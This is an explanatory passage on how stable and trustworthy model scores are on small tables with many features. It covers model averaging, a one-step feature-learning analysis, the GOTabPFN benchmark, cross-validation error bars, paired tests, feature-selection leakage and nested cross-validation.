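When the correlation between models is ρ = 0.6, averaging ten of them reduces the variance by 36%, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than 40%. Models that differ only in their seed share all their training samples, so averaging them removes the variation due to the seed but not the variation due to the samples. Fitting the models to different subsamples lowers the correlation between them but leaves each model with less data.

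Averaging lasso fits makes the result more stable by making it less sparse. In the two-feature example, if half of the fits select A and half select B, the average coefficients are 0.45 and 0.45, close to ridge regression's even split.

The gains can be large when individual fits are very noisy, as with Cheng and Spiegel's networks trained on random labels, or when there are too few samples to choose a model's settings reliably, as with the Gaussian process fitted to 20 older adults.

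### Learning features can make a model more sensitive to its samples

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed networks without nonlinear units when n is below p. They take one gradient step, use the values in one hidden layer as new features and fit ridge regression to them. When the layers are infinitely wide, the result is the ordinary ridge solution multiplied by

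c = 1 + λsa / (1 + sb)

with a = yᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹y and b = yᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹Ky, where K again holds the inner products between samples. The strength of the step, s, grows with the square of the step size and roughly with the cube of the layer's depth. The multiplier c is never below one, and it equals one if there is no ridge penalty.

In the three-feature example with labels 2 and 0 and λ = 1, a is 2.5 and b is 5.5, so c approaches 1.45 as the step gets stronger. Ridge regression kept ¾ of the strong direction and ½ of the weak one. At that limit, multiplying by c raises these fractions to 1.09 and 0.73, which slightly overcorrects the shrinkage in the strong direction and only partly corrects it in the weak one.

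In large tables, c is nearly the same for every training sample, so the variance rises by a factor of c², which would more than double it for c = 1.45. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that when the ridge penalty is small, learning features lowers the bias and raises the variance relative to ordinary ridge regression with the same penalty.

Whether the one-step network beats the best-tuned ridge regression depends on the data. They study features with variance 1 in every direction except one, which has a larger variance. If that direction has variance 11, the noise variance is 1 and there are five features per sample, their theorem guarantees that the network wins when between about 13% and 48% of the sum of squared coefficients lies along the strong direction. If there is no strong direction, or if the target is unrelated to it, the network never beats tuned ridge regression.

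The multiplier differs noticeably from one only if the step is large or the layer is deep. With 5,000 features, this takes a step size of about 70 in the first layer and about 4 in the tenth. The analysis covers a single step in a linear network, so a fully trained nonlinear network may behave differently. It also can't be used to estimate how results vary between random seeds, because the effects of the random starting weights average out in an infinitely wide layer.

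### Does built-in structure make results steadier?

There is very little direct evidence on how stable fitted models are, or how far to trust their reported scores, when tables have fewer samples than features. The most relevant comes from *GOTabPFN* (Habib, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), which used eight biomedical datasets with 62 to 203 samples and 2,000 to 22,283 features.

GOTabPFN arranges the features in a line so that related ones are close together, then cuts the line into segments and replaces each segment with one number, its first principal component. TabPFN-2.5, a predecessor of TabPFN-3, makes predictions from these numbers with its weights unchanged. The method learns these groups of related features rather than taking them from biology.

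Habib and colleagues compared GOTabPFN with TabPFN-Wide and two other adaptations of TabPFN, TuneTables and BETA. They repeated five-fold cross-validation five times, giving 25 test folds, and tried five seeds. The table gives averages over the eight datasets. The last two columns show the standard deviation of accuracy between folds and the difference in accuracy between the best and worst seed within a dataset, both in percentage points.

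| Model | Accuracy, seed 42 | Accuracy, five seeds | Variation between folds | Range between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOTabPFN | 90.6% | 89.9% | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| TuneTables | 88.1% | 88.2% | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 87.5% | 87.9% | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| BETA | 85.0% | 85.6% | 8.1 | 2.9 |

The grouping didn't visibly reduce the variation between folds. GOTabPFN varied less between seeds than TabPFN-Wide did, but about as much as TuneTables, which doesn't group features. Even the advantage over TabPFN-Wide is uncertain, because TabPFN-Wide's scores may come from fewer folds, which alone would make them vary more. On a dataset with 200 samples, all five of its scores are multiples of half a percentage point. A single round of five-fold cross-validation would produce such scores, but an average over 25 folds usually wouldn't.

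A more direct test used a colon-cancer dataset with 62 samples and 2,000 features. TabPFN-2.5 averaged 86.9% accuracy without feature ordering or compression, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points across folds. With both steps, accuracy was 88.2% and the standard deviation was 10.1 points. Compressing the features in random order gave an accuracy of 84.2% and a standard deviation of 10.3 points. The ordering affected average accuracy but didn't make the results steadier across folds.

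The choice of test patients mattered far more than the seed. When Habib and colleagues ran GOTabPFN on the same colon folds with ten different seeds, the average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.46 points. The mean over the ten seeds was 87.2%, and their main results reported the highest of the ten, 88.2%.

### How wide is the error with about 100 samples?

Cross-validation tests a model on every sample once per round, so with 100 samples, 90% accuracy means 90 correct predictions. If we treat the predictions as independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. At 60% accuracy, the interval is about 10 points either way. Varoquaux (2018), in *Cross-validation failure*, also found errors of around 10 points either way for 100 samples in simple experiments motivated by brain imaging.

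The colon dataset has only 62 patients, so the standard error for an accuracy of 88.2% is 4.1 points. Each fold has 12 or 13 patients, so chance alone should make the accuracy vary between folds by about 9 points, which accounts for most of the 10 points observed.

The standard error is larger than the 2 points we would get by dividing those 10 points by √25, because the 25 folds reuse the same 62 patients. Repeating cross-validation averages out chance differences in how we split the patients, but not in which patients joined the study.

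### What paired tests can add

At seed 42, the average accuracies of TabPFN-Wide and GOTabPFN were 87.5% and 90.6%, with standard deviations of 6.0 and 5.5 points. These standard deviations describe the variation between small test folds. As in the crop comparisons, much of that variation cancels if both methods predict the same cases, so the three-point gap may be meaningful even though it is smaller than either standard deviation.

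With seed 42, GOTabPFN was ahead on seven of the eight datasets, with differences from −0.2 to 8.6 points. The average difference was 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if we treat the datasets as independent. That seed happened to give the largest gap of the five. Averaged over all five seeds, the difference was 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. The paired comparison therefore supports a real difference, though a smaller one than in the headline figures.

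We could also compare the methods fold by fold within one dataset, but the ordinary paired t-test understates the variance because the training sets overlap. A common correction by Nadeau and Bengio adds the ratio of test to training samples to the usual variance factor of one over the number of folds. With 25 folds that each hold out a fifth of the samples for testing, the factor rises from 0.04 to 0.29, which makes the standard error 2.7 times as large.

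Habib and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between two methods. In their main results, GOTabPFN beat each of nine competitors on all eight datasets. Eight wins out of eight give a p-value of 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, the smallest possible with eight datasets. Correcting for nine comparisons raises this to 0.07, so GOTabPFN couldn't have passed the usual 0.05 threshold, however large its margins.

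With eight more datasets, the differences became significant. But one of the new datasets has five times as many samples as features, and two of the new tasks use the same set of driver photographs. A paired test also can't correct for a bias that favours one method on every dataset, such as more careful tuning.

### How choosing features too early turns noise into 97% accuracy

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), gives an example of a biased score. The data have 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 features of pure noise, so no method can have a true error rate below 50%. A researcher picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier using only those features. The classifier gives each test sample the label of the most similar training sample.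 Over 50 simulations, the average cross-validated error was 3%.

The mistake is including the test samples when choosing the features. With 50 samples, the correlation between a noise feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 5,000 noise features, about 100 will have a correlation above 0.33 or below -0.33 by chance. For those 100, the class averages in this dataset differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

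Each difference is modest, but together they add up across 100 features. The average squared distance between two samples is about 170 if they belong to the same class and about 230 if they don't, so the nearest neighbour usually has the right label. This holds even for the held-out samples, because their labels were also used to choose the features. In a new group of patients, the difference between the classes would disappear.

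The correct procedure is to remove the test fold first, choose 100 features using only the remaining samples, fit the classifier and then predict the test fold. Feature selection starts from scratch for every fold, so the selected features differ between folds. The average error is then about 50%, as it should be.

Selecting features without the labels avoids this problem. For example, a researcher can keep the 2,000 genes that vary most across all samples, because a gene's variance contains no information about who has the disease. Choosing the genes most strongly associated with the diagnosis causes the problem, and this may have happened in Qasim and Javed's leukaemia comparison.

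Testing a model on samples whose labels it has already been given is a more obvious form of the same mistake. In several further diagnostics on the colon dataset, Habib and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.4% (61 of 62 patients) and, in one diagnostic, perfect separation of the two classes. The cross-validated accuracy was 88.2%. Those diagnostics cover all 62 patients, so the model had presumably been given their labels, and the results are weak evidence of how well it would classify new patients.

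### Nested cross-validation and equal tuning budgets

Choosing settings on the test folds biases a score, just as choosing features on them does, though usually less. Suppose 150 settings are equally good, but their cross-validated accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the scores are independent, the best setting will look about 2.6 points better than it really is. In practice, similar settings get similar scores, which reduces the bias.

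Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by using two loops:

1. Set aside one outer fold for testing.
2. Divide the remaining samples into inner folds and use them to make every choice, including the features, the penalty, the network's size and the seed.
3. Refit the chosen model on all the samples outside the outer fold, and test it once on that fold.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the results.

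Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 150 settings takes 3,755 fits. Ridge regression needs far fewer because the leave-one-out formula evaluates each penalty from a single fit. Each outer fold may choose different settings, so the score measures the whole procedure rather than one particular model.

Habib and colleagues describe their protocol as nested, but they list a single best configuration for each dataset, including the seed. Fully nested tuning normally chooses a separate configuration for each outer fold, so the test folds may have influenced their choice.

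Their results on the colon dataset suggest the same conclusion. GOTabPFN divides the samples into clusters before it orders the features. Tuning chose ten clusters, which gave an accuracy of 88.2%. With 3, 4, 5, 7, 12 or 15 clusters and all other settings unchanged, accuracy was between 82.7% and 84.4%, below the 86.9% that TabPFN-2.5 reached without ordering or compression. There is no obvious reason for ten clusters to be so much better than seven or twelve, so the search probably found a combination of settings that happened to suit these 62 patients.

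Unequal tuning can distort a comparison further. Habib and colleagues gave 150 tuning trials per dataset to GOTabPFN and to competitors that normally need tuning, but ran the other methods with their recommended settings. They justify this by saying that the developers of several pre-trained models say the models need no tuning. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods as people use them, but if the test folds influence the tuning, only the tuned methods benefit from the bias. A fairer test would tune every method inside the outer loop with the same number of trials or the same computing time.

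One of their control experiments suggests how much this could matter. They used the lasso to select features and passed them to the same TabPFN-2.5 model, trying only three penalty strengths. With the weakest penalty, accuracy averaged 90.5% over the eight datasets, compared with 91.1% for GOTabPFN after 150 trials on each.
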